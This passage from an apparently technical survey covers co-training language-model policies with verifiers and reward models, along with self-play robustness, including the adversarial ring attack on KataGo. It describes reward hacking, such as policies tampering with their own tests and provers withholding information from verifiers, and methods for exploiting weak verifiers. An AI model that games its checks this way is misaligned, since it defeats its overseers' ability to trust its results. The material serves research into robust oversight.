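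In simulations, removing only the discriminator left the harmony strong but made the chords less varied. Twelve experienced musicians rated the full system significantly higher than an earlier one for speed of adaptation and sense of control. That comparison doesn't isolate the discriminator's effect, because the earlier system also had less training data and no separate bonus for varied output.

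Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, multiply the two rewards instead of adding them. Their method, VARL, gives an output no reward if it fails the verifier. If it passes, the reward is the discriminator's estimate that it came from the demonstrations. When the discriminator best-responds, the expected reward is

$$\alpha \sum_z \frac{\rho(z)\,\pi(z)}{\rho(z)+\pi(z)},$$

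where $\alpha$ is the share of outputs that pass, and $\rho$ and $\pi$ are the probabilities of feature $z$ in the demonstrations and in the policy's outputs. The sum reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the two distributions match. A policy that passes 60% of the time and matches perfectly therefore earns 0.3. The researchers avoided using the discriminator's log-odds as the reward, because the sum would then be negative and passing more often could lower the total.

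Damani and colleagues tested VARL on arithmetic puzzles in which the policy could tamper with its own tests. Ordinary training on the flawed verifier soon produced almost nothing but tampering, and the rate stayed above 96% with a KL penalty at every strength they tried. Under VARL, tampering rose briefly around step 30 and then fell to about 1%, while true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. They suggest that once tampering became common, the discriminator learned to recognize it as a sign that an output came from the policy. Adding the verifier's and discriminator's rewards together worked much less well on this task, because a tampered output still earned the verifier's part of the reward.

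VARL includes several defences against the failures seen in GANs. Half of the discriminator's examples of policy outputs come from recent training and half from the whole run, to limit forgetting. The discriminator also stops updating while its accuracy on the latest outputs is 80% or higher. Like Wu and colleagues' threshold and the rule for ARA's Auditor, this limits the verifier's training when it is ahead of the policy.

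Damani and colleagues say their engineering reduced the instability of training but did not eliminate it. When the discriminator read whole stories in a writing task, it relied heavily on their length, and the policy's stories swung between longer and shorter. Giving the discriminator a summary of each story made training steadier.

### Resemblance is not correctness

The best discriminator against a given policy scores an output based only on how common it is in the demonstrations and in the policy's outputs. Suppose a correct but unusual method appears in 1% of the demonstrations and 9% of the policy's outputs. The method scores 0.1, while a mistake that is equally common in both scores 0.5. Without another reward, training would favor the mistake over the correct method.

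In Damani and colleagues' experiments on a bug-fixing task, a policy trained only on the discriminator's reward learned to make small, human-looking edits but fixed no more bugs than before. VARL kept the edits small and raised the share of bugs fixed from 50% to 65%. The unit tests produced the improvement in correctness, and the discriminator influenced only how the policy passed them.

A discriminator can also miss an exploit that is common in the demonstrations. About 10% of the demonstrations for the arithmetic puzzles contained tampering, so a policy that imitated them perfectly would have tampered too. VARL's policy ended up tampering at a much lower rate, which is encouraging, but the theory doesn't guarantee this.

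GAN training also isn't meant to produce a useful verifier. At equilibrium, the discriminator gives every output the same score, so it can no longer rank them. This happens because it is trained to label everything the policy produces as fake, even outputs as good as real data. Those labels become less accurate as the policy improves if the verifier is supposed to recognize good work. ARA reduces this problem by labeling only the Hacker's most suspicious outputs as bad.

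## What self-play in games shows about robustness

Self-play, where a program learns a game by playing copies of itself, gives unusually direct evidence about whether a long arms race produces a player that is hard to beat or only one that beats the opponents it has met. The developer keeps the trained player, and anyone can train a new opponent to attack it, whereas a GAN's developer usually keeps the generator and discards the discriminator.

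### Progress against one's own past

Researchers in coevolution, who evolve two populations against each other, were studying this question by the 1990s. In predator-prey experiments, they score each predator by how well it does against the current prey, so its score is relative. A success rate that stays at 50% could mean that both sides are improving, that they are cycling through the same strategies, or that neither is changing.

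Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, reproduced such problems in games whose players are numbers. For example, suppose each player is a pair of numbers, and the winner is the player with the higher number in the position where the two players are closer. Player A is (1, 6), B is (4, 5) and C is (2, 4). A beats B because 6 is more than 5, and C beats A because 2 is more than 1. A population that moves from B to A to C beats its predecessor at each step but ends up lower in both positions than it started. B also beats C, so the population can return to B and repeat the cycle. Later researchers used a number game for the simulation of disengaging hosts and parasites described earlier.

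In 1995 Cliff and Miller proposed distinguishing progress from cycling by matching each generation's champion against the other population's champions from all earlier generations. Newer champions still beat old opponents if the population is progressing, but some old opponents start to win again if it is cycling.

Miconi and Channon ran a fuller version of this test in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*. Their simulated creatures were made of jointed blocks and competed to get closer to a cube. They took every tenth champion from 500 generations of each population and matched all of them against each other. In one run, a population settled on a single type of creature after about 120 generations and mostly refined it from then on. At several points, newer creatures lost to opponents that their ancestors had beaten.

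Rosin and Belew (1997) had already suggested a remedy, the hall of fame, which saves good individuals from earlier generations and keeps using them as opponents. The mixture of past provers in OpenAI's experiment is much like this.

A hall of fame protects a player against its own past opponents but doesn't necessarily make it strong in general. Miconi and Channon describe an experiment by Nolfi and Floreano, who evolved simulated predators and prey with and without a hall of fame. With the hall of fame, newer individuals were significantly better at beating old opponents, but in some circumstances they lost to individuals that had evolved without it. Miconi and Channon therefore recommend testing players against opponents from separate runs.

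### Fictitious play, PSRO and leagues

In fictitious play, which dates from 1951, each player keeps a record of all the opponent's past choices and picks the best response to the whole record rather than to the latest choice alone.

In the game with two exploits, suppose the verifier has checked for A in 55 of the first 100 rounds. Exploit B would have earned 0.55 on average, so a policy that responds to the verifier's average does honest work, which earns 0.6. A policy that responded only to the latest check would have cheated. In two-player zero-sum games with a finite list of strategies, if each player responds to the other's average, their average choices converge to a Nash equilibrium. Convergence is slow, because after 1,000 rounds a new choice changes the average by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

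Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, extend the idea to neural networks. Each trained network counts as one strategy:

1. The stored networks on each side play those on the other, and the results fill a table.
2. An algorithm uses the table to choose a mixture of stored opponents, often a Nash equilibrium of this small game.
3. Reinforcement learning trains a new network against opponents drawn from the mixture.
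4. The new network joins the store, and the process repeats.

PSRO is ordinary self-play when the mixture contains only the latest opponent, and it behaves like fictitious play when all past opponents get equal weight. Using an equilibrium mixture can be much faster than either. In the exploit game, once the store holds both exploits and both checks, the equilibrium mixture is the coin toss that makes honest work the best response.

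PSRO prepares a player only for opponents that somebody has found. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, therefore used some of its networks to look for weaknesses. DeepMind organized the networks into a league. The main agents, which DeepMind wanted to keep, train against the whole league, including frozen copies of past players, and get extra practice against opponents they tend to lose to. Main exploiters attack the current main agents, and league exploiters look for weaknesses shared across the league.

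Frozen copies of the exploiters also join the league, so the main agents keep practising against each weakness after the exploiter has stopped targeting it. Like OpenAI's sneaky prover, an exploiter doesn't need to be good at the task in general.

### The spinning-top claim

The number of past opponents a pool needs depends on how many strategies beat each other in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each choice beats one of the others and loses to the third. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue that the number of strategies in such cycles depends on skill. They claim that most games people enjoy combine cycles with transitive play, in which a stronger player always beats a weaker one, and that this gives the games the shape of a spinning top. Height stands for skill, and width for how many strategies at that level form cycles. The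 top is narrow at both ends and widest in the middle.

"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that some games contain very long cycles of strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. In a long game, each player can use its early moves to signal a number that identifies its strategy, while both players can still win or lose. They then play to the result that an agreed table lists for that pair of numbers, and the table can contain any cycle. This method gives a cycle of 47 strategies in tic-tac-toe. In Go, each player can signal about 1,000 bits using half of the board, enough for a cycle of $2^{1000}$ strategies. Nobody would play like this, so the proof doesn't show how much cycling a learning program would meet.

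Experiments suggest that cycles become rarer near the top of the skill range. For each of several games, Czarnecki and colleagues built about 1,000 players from search programs of different strengths, including some that tried to lose. They found a Nash equilibrium over all the players, put the players it used into the first group, removed them and repeated the process with the rest. The groups were largest at middling skill. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same pattern in more than 10,000 records of Xiangqi (Chinese chess) games from an online platform.

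The shape also affects training. In an idealized version, where every strategy at one level beats every strategy below it, a pool keeps improving if each newcomer beats every member and the pool is at least as large as the widest level it still has to climb through. Czarnecki and colleagues tested a looser rule on their sampled players, in which the newcomer only had to beat the pool on average and then replaced its oldest member. Small pools cycled, while pools above a critical size reached the strongest strategy in almost all experiments. They use this to explain why AlphaStar benefited from exploiters, which add styles of play that the pool lacks.

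If the contest between policies and verifiers had the same shape, co-training would be hardest at middling ability, and cycling would fade as both models improved. A developer who started from a strong pretrained verifier could then get by with a small set of old attacks.

But the claim doesn't cover every game. In Blotto, two players divide their forces among several battlefields without seeing each other's choice, and at higher levels of play they have to mix over more strategies. A verifier that can make only a few checks against many possible exploits has a similar problem, so the number of strategies in play could grow as the policy improves.

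### Beating a superhuman Go program

If Go were shaped like a spinning top, cycles involving its strongest players should be rare. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found such a cycle by attacking KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo also searches possible continuations, and the number of visits measures how much it searches.

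The adversary trained against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with an early version without search and moving on to stronger ones. While planning its moves, it could query KataGo's network to predict the replies.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against the latest version of KataGo playing without search. Training the adversary took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

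Repeating the attack against the patched version of KataGo produced a second adversary, which won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. It also won 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Even when the unpatched version used 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary won 72% of 50 games. Training this adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

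The second adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs, even though it beats KataGo, which beats human professionals.

Wang and colleagues present this cycle as evidence against the idea that games like Go become more transitive as skill increases. It is a serious counterexample, though one adversary isn't enough to establish how common such cycles are. Czarnecki and colleagues probably missed such opponents because they sampled general-purpose search programs, none of them trained to exploit a particular player.

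Two other superhuman programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the method from the adversary's games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time.

### The attempted repairs

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. A version from May 2023 won all 50 of its test games against the original adversary with only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring attack.

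In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two new ones. The first new defence was an explicit arms race. For nine rounds, they trained KataGo until its results against the latest adversary stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the new KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself.

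Their other defence used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods and might therefore evaluate a large ring incorrectly. The researchers used self-play alone to train a vision transformer, which can directly relate distant parts of the board. They estimate that it reaches the level of top human players at 32,768 visits.

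The table shows how often new adversaries won. More visits make the defended program harder to beat, so only rows with the same number of visits are directly comparable.

| Defence | New adversary | Defender's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Further-trained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | A new attack without rings | 512 | 91% |
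| More attack positions, May 2024 | Further-trained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Further-trained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Before these defences, the original adversary had won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The defences made attacks harder, but every defended program still lost often to a new adversary.

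Forgetting can't explain the arms-race result. With at least 16 visits, each new KataGo could typically beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds, since its training data still included games against them. Each adversary could also beat the earlier versions of KataGo. By Cliff and Miller's test, both sides made steady progress, with no sign of a cycle. Yet the last adversary still won with a variation of the original ring attack.

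KataGo learned to stop the variations of the ring attack it had encountered, but not to defend against ring attacks in general. The variations differed in details such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it. People find these differences subtle and can defend against all the variations about equally easily. An opponent pool can preserve a defence but can't make it broader than the attacks in the pool.

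The arms race gave partial protection. The separately trained adversary used less than 5% as much computing power as the defender, but its training stalled at a 4% win rate when KataGo used 4,096 visits. Another separately trained adversary also failed when KataGo searched more deeply. The adversary from the last round, which had built on all the earlier rounds, did much better. If the researchers had tested only with the two separate adversaries, they would have overestimated how safe KataGo was at high search.

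Over the nine rounds, training adversaries to find new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training defenders against known ones. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for faster ways to generate varied attacks, or using methods such as PSRO to find them automatically.

The original adversary won 2.5% of games against the vision transformer at 512 visits without further training, so convolution wasn't the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead. A program that plays only copies of itself may rarely see the positions that would expose the weakness. Leagues and regularized Nash methods might do better, but the researchers didn't test them in Go.

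Go should be a favorable case for robustness. It is zero-sum, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the programs are far better than any human. A language-model verifier usually has none of these advantages, but it can send a doubtful output to a person or run more tests, while a Go program has to answer every move by itself.

The attackers also had the advantage of a frozen target. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the defender while the attacker is still learning, as co-training does. This could make an exploit harder to develop during a run, but if a developer later reuses the finished verifier without updating it, the target is fixed again.

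### Self-play between language models

Some language-model experiments include similar tests. Kenton and colleagues matched earlier debaters against later ones, which is similar to Cliff and Miller's comparison, and OpenAI's prover-verifier experiment used separate attackers, which are similar to the new adversaries in Go.

Language-model self-play also needs rules that stop players from winning in useless ways. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) describes a game in which an attacker rewrites requests and a defender answers them. If every request were harmful, the defender could win by refusing everything, so the game includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The attacker rewrites these too.

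Longer self-play training isn't always better. In a two-player zero-sum game, players who exploit the rules more fully get closer to equilibrium play, which is what the developer wants. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) analyses a game in which a challenger sets software problems for a solver. The solver does best by solving every problem, but the challenger has a dominant strategy (one that is best whatever the solver does) that can earn it the maximum reward at the solver's expense. The researchers therefore don't want self-play to continue until the players have fully exploited the rules. They add that a challenger unaware of its training set-up might never find such a strategy, even if it were superintelligent.

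## Order of play in Stackelberg and Nash formulations

Whether equilibrium play is good for the developer depends on the players' rewards and on which player commits first. Researchers who model co-training disagree about which player that should be.

### One problem, three games

Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's parameters and $\phi$ for the verifier's. The policy tries to raise its average score $J(\theta,\phi)$, and the verifier tries to lower its loss $L(\theta,\phi)$, such as its error on labelled outputs from the policy. With simultaneous play, the solution is a Nash equilibrium:

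$$\theta^* \in \arg\max_\theta J(\theta,\phi^*), \qquad \phi^* \in \arg\min_\phi L(\theta^*,\phi).$$

A verifier that leads takes into account how the policy will respond:

$$\min_\phi L(\theta^*(\phi),\phi), \qquad \theta^*(\phi) \in \arg\max_\theta J(\theta,\phi).$$

A policy that leads takes into account how the verifier will respond:

$$\max_\theta J(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)), \qquad \phi^*(\theta) \in \arg\min_\phi L(\theta,\phi).$$

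A Stackelberg leader accounts for the follower's response when choosing its move, so updating first does not by itself make a player the leader. In OpenAI's prover-verifier experiment, the verifier trained first in each round, but only on earlier provers' solutions, so its training did not account for the next prover's response.

In the game with two exploits, where honest work earns 0.6, the policy's average reward is 0.6 in all three versions. A verifier that leads commits to checking for exploit A with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and the policy can then do no better than honest work. A policy that leads chooses honest work, because if it committed to using A and B equally often, the verifier would catch half of its attempts and it would earn only 0.5. In a two-player zero-sum game with a finite list of strategies, the order of play never changes the average reward if both players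 can randomize.

The order of play affects which verifier the developer ends up with. If the verifier leads, or if both players choose at once, its checks must be balanced enough to make cheating unprofitable. If the policy leads and commits to honest work, every way of checking is a best response, including always checking for A, which would fail as soon as the policy could change its strategy.

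The order also matters if the verifier can't randomize. A verifier that leads with a fixed check lets the policy earn 1 by using the other exploit. Many reward models can't randomize, because they always give the same output the same score.

The outcomes differ further when the game is no longer zero-sum. Suppose again that each check lowers the verifier's payoff by 0.01 and that the verifier may skip checking.

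| Who commits first | Rounds with a check | Rounds with cheating | Policy's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80% | 2% | 0.6 |
| Verifier | Just over 80% | 0% | 0.6 |
| Policy | 0% | Just under 2% | About 0.608 |

A verifier that leads has committed to checking, so it keeps checking even though the policy never cheats. If the policy leads instead, it cheats so rarely that checking isn't worth the resources, so the verifier never checks. In this game, a developer who wants no cheating is better off having the verifier lead.

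### Why the prover should not lead

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game that OpenAI later adapted. The verifier answers a yes-or-no question after a more powerful prover sends it a message arguing for "yes", whether or not that is correct. The verifier's loss is $-\log$ of the probability it gives to the correct answer, and the prover's loss is $-\log$ of the probability the verifier gives to "yes".

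A good protocol has two properties. It is complete if some prover can convince the verifier whenever the answer is yes, and sound if no prover can do so when the answer is no. Anil and colleagues assume that a verifier with both properties exists and ask which orders of play lead to it:

- If the verifier leads, a pair of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when the protocol is complete and sound. Any other rule leaves the verifier with some loss, so it gains by switching to a good one.
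- If both choose at once, the good protocol is a Nash equilibrium, but so are some useless ones. For example, the verifier may ignore every message while the prover sends nothing worth reading. Neither gains by changing alone.
- If the prover leads, the good protocol may not be an equilibrium at all, and an equilibrium may be useless.

The results for the first two cases also require the verifier to choose its rule before it sees the question. Otherwise it could choose a rule that always gives the right answer to that one question without checking a proof. Anil and colleagues considered eight combinations of who moves first and when the question appears, and the good protocol was an equilibrium in only three of them.

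A small example proves the result for a leading prover. The question is whether a hidden bit is 1, and both values are equally likely. The prover sees the bit and can send "1" only if the bit is 1, "0" only if the bit is 0, and a blank message in either case. The message "1" therefore proves that the bit is 1.

If the prover commits to revealing the bit, the verifier learns to give "yes" a probability of zero whenever it reads "0", which makes the prover's loss infinite. If the prover instead commits to sending only blanks, the verifier does best by giving each answer a probability of one half, and the prover's loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The prover therefore does better by telling the verifier nothing, a failure Anil and colleagues call "flood-the-zone", after the tactic of spreading so much misinformation that people can't tell what is true.

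The same reasoning applies beyond the example. Let $s(z)$ be the share of questions with the answer yes among those for which the prover sends message $z$. A verifier that follows and has only the message to go on will give "yes" exactly this probability. Averaged over all messages, $s(z)$ equals the overall share of yes-questions, $\bar{s}$, whatever the prover does. Since $-\log$ is a convex function,

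$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log s(z)\big] \geq -\log \bar{s},$$

and the two sides are equal only if the messages carry no information. Any information the prover reveals therefore increases its own loss. If the prover's reward were simply the probability of "yes", it would be indifferent to how much it revealed, which is hardly better for the developer.

Anticipating the verifier's response also reverses the direction in which gradient descent moves the prover. Let $a$ be the probability that the prover sends "1" when the bit is 1, and $b$ the probability that it sends "0" when the bit is 0. With $\lambda$ for a small smoothing constant in the verifier's loss, define

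$$u = \frac{1-b}{1-a+\lambda(2-a-b)}.$$

Once the verifier has adapted, the derivative of the prover's loss with respect to $a$ is

$$-\log(1+u) \;\text{ in simultaneous play}, \qquad -\log(1+u) + u \;\text{ if the prover leads}.$$

The first expression is negative and the second positive, because $\log(1+u)$ is less than $u$. When $a$ and $b$ are both one half and the smoothing is very weak, $u$ is about 1. In simultaneous play, the derivative is then about $-0.69$, and the prover learns to send the proof more often. If the prover leads, the derivative is about $+0.31$, and the prover learns to send the proof less often.

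The extra $u$ comes from the verifier's response to blanks. When the prover sends more proofs, a larger share of blanks comes from cases where the bit is 0, so the verifier learns to trust blanks less. A prover that moves first accounts for this response and withholds the proof.

Anil and colleagues prove that gradient descent reaches the good protocol in this example when the prover and verifier move simultaneously, and the useless one when the prover leads. Their proof for simultaneous play assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover, so the verifier has always adapted before the prover moves. Training still reaches the good protocol because the prover's updates don't account for that adaptation.

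The experiments used alternating updates to train the two players, since computing a follower's response takes a lot of compute. The verifier was then frozen while the prover kept training, to test whether the verifier's rule would still work if the verifier had led. On two small tasks the verifier passed this test, whereas a verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted every false claim.

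### A theorem about a prover that can do anything

Kirchner and colleagues prove a similar result for written solutions. Their game has a verifier and a prover with helpful and sneaky roles. The players are in equilibrium with the verifier leading exactly when the protocol is complete, meaning the helpful prover's solutions are always correct and accepted, and sound, meaning no prover of the same class can get a wrong solution accepted.

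The theorem assumes that the prover can be any deterministic function from problems to solutions. For any verifier with a weakness, some prover in this class exploits that weakness on every problem where it occurs. A real language model learns in small steps from its starting point and may never find the weakness, so training could settle on a flawed verifier. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that language models don't meet the theorem's assumption and that training neural networks isn't guaranteed to find the equilibrium efficiently.

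The theorem also requires the prover's reward to be higher for any solution that fits the prover's role than for any that doesn't. The CGC reward meets this condition, but SRC does not, because it can penalize a below-average score more heavily than a mismatch with the role. The experiments showed steadier progress under SRC, so the theorem does not explain their best results.

### Iterative RLHF with the policy as leader

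In iterative reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a policy against a reward model and keeps retraining the reward model on human preferences between the policy's latest outputs. Gauthier and colleagues make the policy the leader because those outputs determine what the reward model learns next.

The policy's true objective is then $F(\theta) = J(\theta,\phi^*(\theta))$. A change in $\theta$ affects it in two ways: the policy writes different outputs, and the reward model trained on those outputs scores them differently. By the chain rule,

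$$\frac{dF}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial\phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}.$$

To find $d\phi^*/d\theta$, we can use the fact that the gradient of the reward model's loss is zero at its best response, so $\nabla_\phi L(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)) = 0$ for every $\theta$. Differentiating this equation gives

$$L_{\phi\phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} + L_{\phi\theta} = 0,$$

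where the subscripts mark second derivatives. Solving for $d\phi^*/d\theta$ and substituting,

$$\frac{dF}{d\theta} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}}_{\text{ordinary policy gradient}} \; \underbrace{-\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial\phi}\,L_{\phi\phi}^{-1}L_{\phi\theta}}_{\text{steering term}}.$$

The steering term has the same role as the extra $u$ in the hidden-bit game. Gauthier and colleagues show that it acts like a bonus added to the reward for each output. The bonus is positive if giving that output more weight in the reward model's training data would raise the average score of the policy's outputs, and negative if it would lower that average.

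Standard iterative RLHF leaves this term out. The policy moves towards outputs that the current reward model overrates. New labels then correct the reward model on those outputs, but by then the policy has moved to others that the reward model overrates. Gauthier and colleagues call the resulting failure alignment collapse. They also say that retraining reinforces the errors, but accurate labels should correct an error once the reward model trains on them, so the policy's repeated moves to new errors are the more plausible explanation.

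### Why anticipation helps here and hurts there

A policy that anticipates the verifier's response is a problem for Anil and colleagues and a cure for Gauthier and colleagues. The difference lies in what the labels describe. Suppose a reward model trains on squared error and can raise or lower all its scores by the same amount without a penalty. At its best fit, its errors on the policy's outputs must average zero, so

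$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[r_{\phi^*(\theta)}(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[U(y)\big],$$

where $r$ is the proxy reward for output $y$ and $U$ the true reward. A policy that leads therefore earns the true reward on average, and apart from any KL penalty it can only do better by writing better outputs.

In the hidden-bit game, a verifier that moves second is just as accurate on average, but the correct answer depends only on the question. The prover can't change that answer, so it can influence only how much the verifier learns.

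This argument does not carry over directly to reward models trained on pairwise comparisons, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores. It also doesn't show how accurate the reward model is on outputs that the leading policy doesn't write, and a robust verifier needs to be accurate on those outputs.

### Foresighted policy optimization

Gauthier and colleagues' correction, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), restores the steering term. The exact term requires inverting a matrix with a row for every parameter of the reward model, so they simplify it to how much training on an output would change that output's own score. With squared error, this gives a correction of

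$$-\big(r(y)-U(y)\big)\,\lVert\nabla_\phi r(y)\rVert^2.$$

The correction penalizes outputs that the reward model overrates and favors those it underrates. It is largest where the score is most sensitive to the reward model's parameters.

This relaxed version needs the true reward for every output it scores. A second version, called lookahead, replaces the correction with the change in the output's score from the reward model's latest update. If that update lowered the score, lookahead treats the output as overrated. Lookahead needs no labels beyond those already used to train the reward model.

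The researchers compared both versions with standard iterative RLHF in the 1-billion-parameter set-up described earlier, where they trained only the reward model's final layer. Each trained policy answered the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and an LLM judge compared the answers.

| Version of FPO | Wins against standard training | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
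|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

Besides foresight, the relaxed version has the advantage of using the simulated rater's judgments to choose which of eight candidate answers the policy trains on. Standard training uses those judgments only to update the reward model. Lookahead gives the fairer comparison, and its lead is small, with a win rate of 52.5% when each tie counts as half a win. All these results come from a single random seed.

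The simulated rater was also an unusual stand-in for people, because it was a copy of the policy's starting model and preferred answers it would have been likely to write. FPO may therefore have helped partly by keeping the policy close to its starting model, as a KL penalty does. The comparison doesn't include the starting model, so we can't tell from it whether standard training made the answers worse.

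Some of the relaxed version's wins may reflect caution, since the judge was instructed to penalize confident falsehoods. In one published example, the relaxed version declined to answer which common vaccines permanently alter DNA, while the other two policies correctly answered that none do.

A small simulation with a known true reward gives clearer evidence of collapse. The reward model was a network with two hidden layers of 32 units, trained on the 50 most recent outputs. Standard training first moved towards the best action and then drifted away, while relaxed FPO reached it.

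However, two simpler changes also worked. Widening the hidden layers to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse, and keeping all past outputs in the training data brought standard training close to the best action. Increasing the number of stored recent outputs from 1 to 500 did not consistently help. These results fit the two-exploit game, where the cycle ends once the verifier has enough capacity to retain every exploit. The missing steering term may make collapse possible, but the reward model's limited capacity and memory seem to matter as much.

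The derivation assumes that the reward model's loss curves upwards everywhere, so that there is always a single best response. This assumption failed at all 81 points that Gauthier and colleagues checked in the simulation. Even so, the simplified correction moved the policy in nearly the same direction as one that used the full matrix.

### The reward model as leader

*Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (Shen, Yang and Chen, 2024) reverses the roles, so that the reward model leads and the policy follows. The problem is called bilevel because one optimization problem is nested inside another. The reward model must correctly predict human preferences between pairs of outputs from the policy that maximizes its score. This is close to the requirement for a robust verifier, which must be accurate on the outputs that optimization against it produces.

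PARL, a method Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the same order. It differentiates through the follower's best response, much as Gauthier and colleagues do with the roles swapped. Shen and colleagues object that this requires the policy's objective to have the same convenient curvature, which reinforcement-learning objectives lack. PARL also needs second derivatives of that objective, which take a lot of computation.

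Shen and colleagues avoid both problems by adding a penalty for a policy that isn't a best response:

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\; L(\theta,\phi) + \lambda\Big(\max_{\theta'} J(\theta',\phi) - J(\theta,\phi)\Big).$$

The term in brackets is the score the policy could still gain, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily it counts. Each iteration has three steps:

1. A separate policy trains against the current reward model until it is close to a best response.
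2. The algorithm compares the scores of this policy's outputs with those of the main policy's outputs.
3. It updates the reward model and the main policy together to reduce the combined loss.

The penalty trains the reward model to give lower scores to outputs that the separate policy favors and higher scores to the main policy's outputs. This resembles training against an exploit-seeking policy, except that nobody has checked whether the separate policy's outputs are bad. The penalty also makes the main policy more likely to produce those outputs, and the preference labels apply to them once it does.

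The method provably converges for problems with finitely many states and actions, if the rewards are smooth and the separate policy is accurate enough on average. Bringing the policy closer to its best response requires a larger $\lambda$, and the proven bound on the number of iterations grows at least in proportion to $\lambda$. Under that bound, bringing the policy ten times closer takes at least ten times as many iterations, each of which includes a reinforcement-learning run.

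In one special case the inner problem has an exact solution. If the policy writes a single response and a KL penalty of strength $\tau$ ties it to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, its best response satisfies

$$r(y) = \tau \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \text{constant}$$

for each prompt. Substituting this into the preference loss removes the reward model and leaves an objective for the policy alone. The result is close to direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, while the bilevel version needs pairs from the current policy. The leader-follower problem goes away, but so does the separate verifier that the developer might have wanted to keep.

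*A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (Sikchi, Saran and colleagues, 2022) allows either the policy or the reward model to lead. The policy learns to imitate an expert by maximizing the learned reward. The reward model learns from rankings of behavior, such as "the expert's behavior is better than the policy's", and people can add rankings of imperfect attempts. It learns to score the lower-ranked behavior near 0 and the higher-ranked behavior near a chosen value $k$.

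At an equilibrium of this game, there is a bound on how far the policy's true reward can differ from the expert's. The bound depends on how well the policy maximizes the learned reward and how well the reward model fits the rankings, but not on which player leads. When ranking errors dominate, halving the bound requires cutting the reward model's squared error to a sixteenth.

Sikchi and colleagues report that the two orders of play have complementary benefits when the environment changes during training. They see the choice of leader as a way to reach the equilibrium, whereas Anil and colleagues see it as determining whether the equilibrium is a good one. One reason for the difference is that the ranking game has trusted information about which behavior is better, and its policy can earn more by behaving like the expert.

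### Choosing a leader

The different choices partly reflect what each group wants to keep. Anil and colleagues want a verifier that no prover can fool, including a stronger one that appears later. When the verifier leads, its objective scores each possible rule against the policy's best response to that rule, so the objective includes robustness. Gauthier and colleagues want a better policy and will retrain the reward model anyway. The policy leads in their formulation, and its objective doesn't depend on how the reward model scores outputs that the policy never writes. Shen and colleagues want a reward that produces good behavior when a policy maximizes it, so the reward model's objective has to account for the policy's response.

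The leader also needs to predict the follower, and a reward model is much easier to predict than a policy. A reward model learns by fitting labelled examples, so its next update depends mainly on the data, and lookahead estimated the direction of its errors correctly about 93% of the time. Predicting how a policy will respond to a new reward model can take a full reinforcement-learning run. Having the policy lead therefore takes less compute, though a developer may prefer the guarantees of a leading verifier.

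The source of the labels creates a similar difference. In mathematics, a program can use an answer key to label any solution, including one from an attacker trained only to test the verifier. When people supply the labels, they usually judge what the current policy has already written, so the reward model can learn about those outputs only afterwards. A reward model that leads would need labels for the outputs that each candidate version of itself would encourage, which is practical when a program does the checking but much harder when people do.

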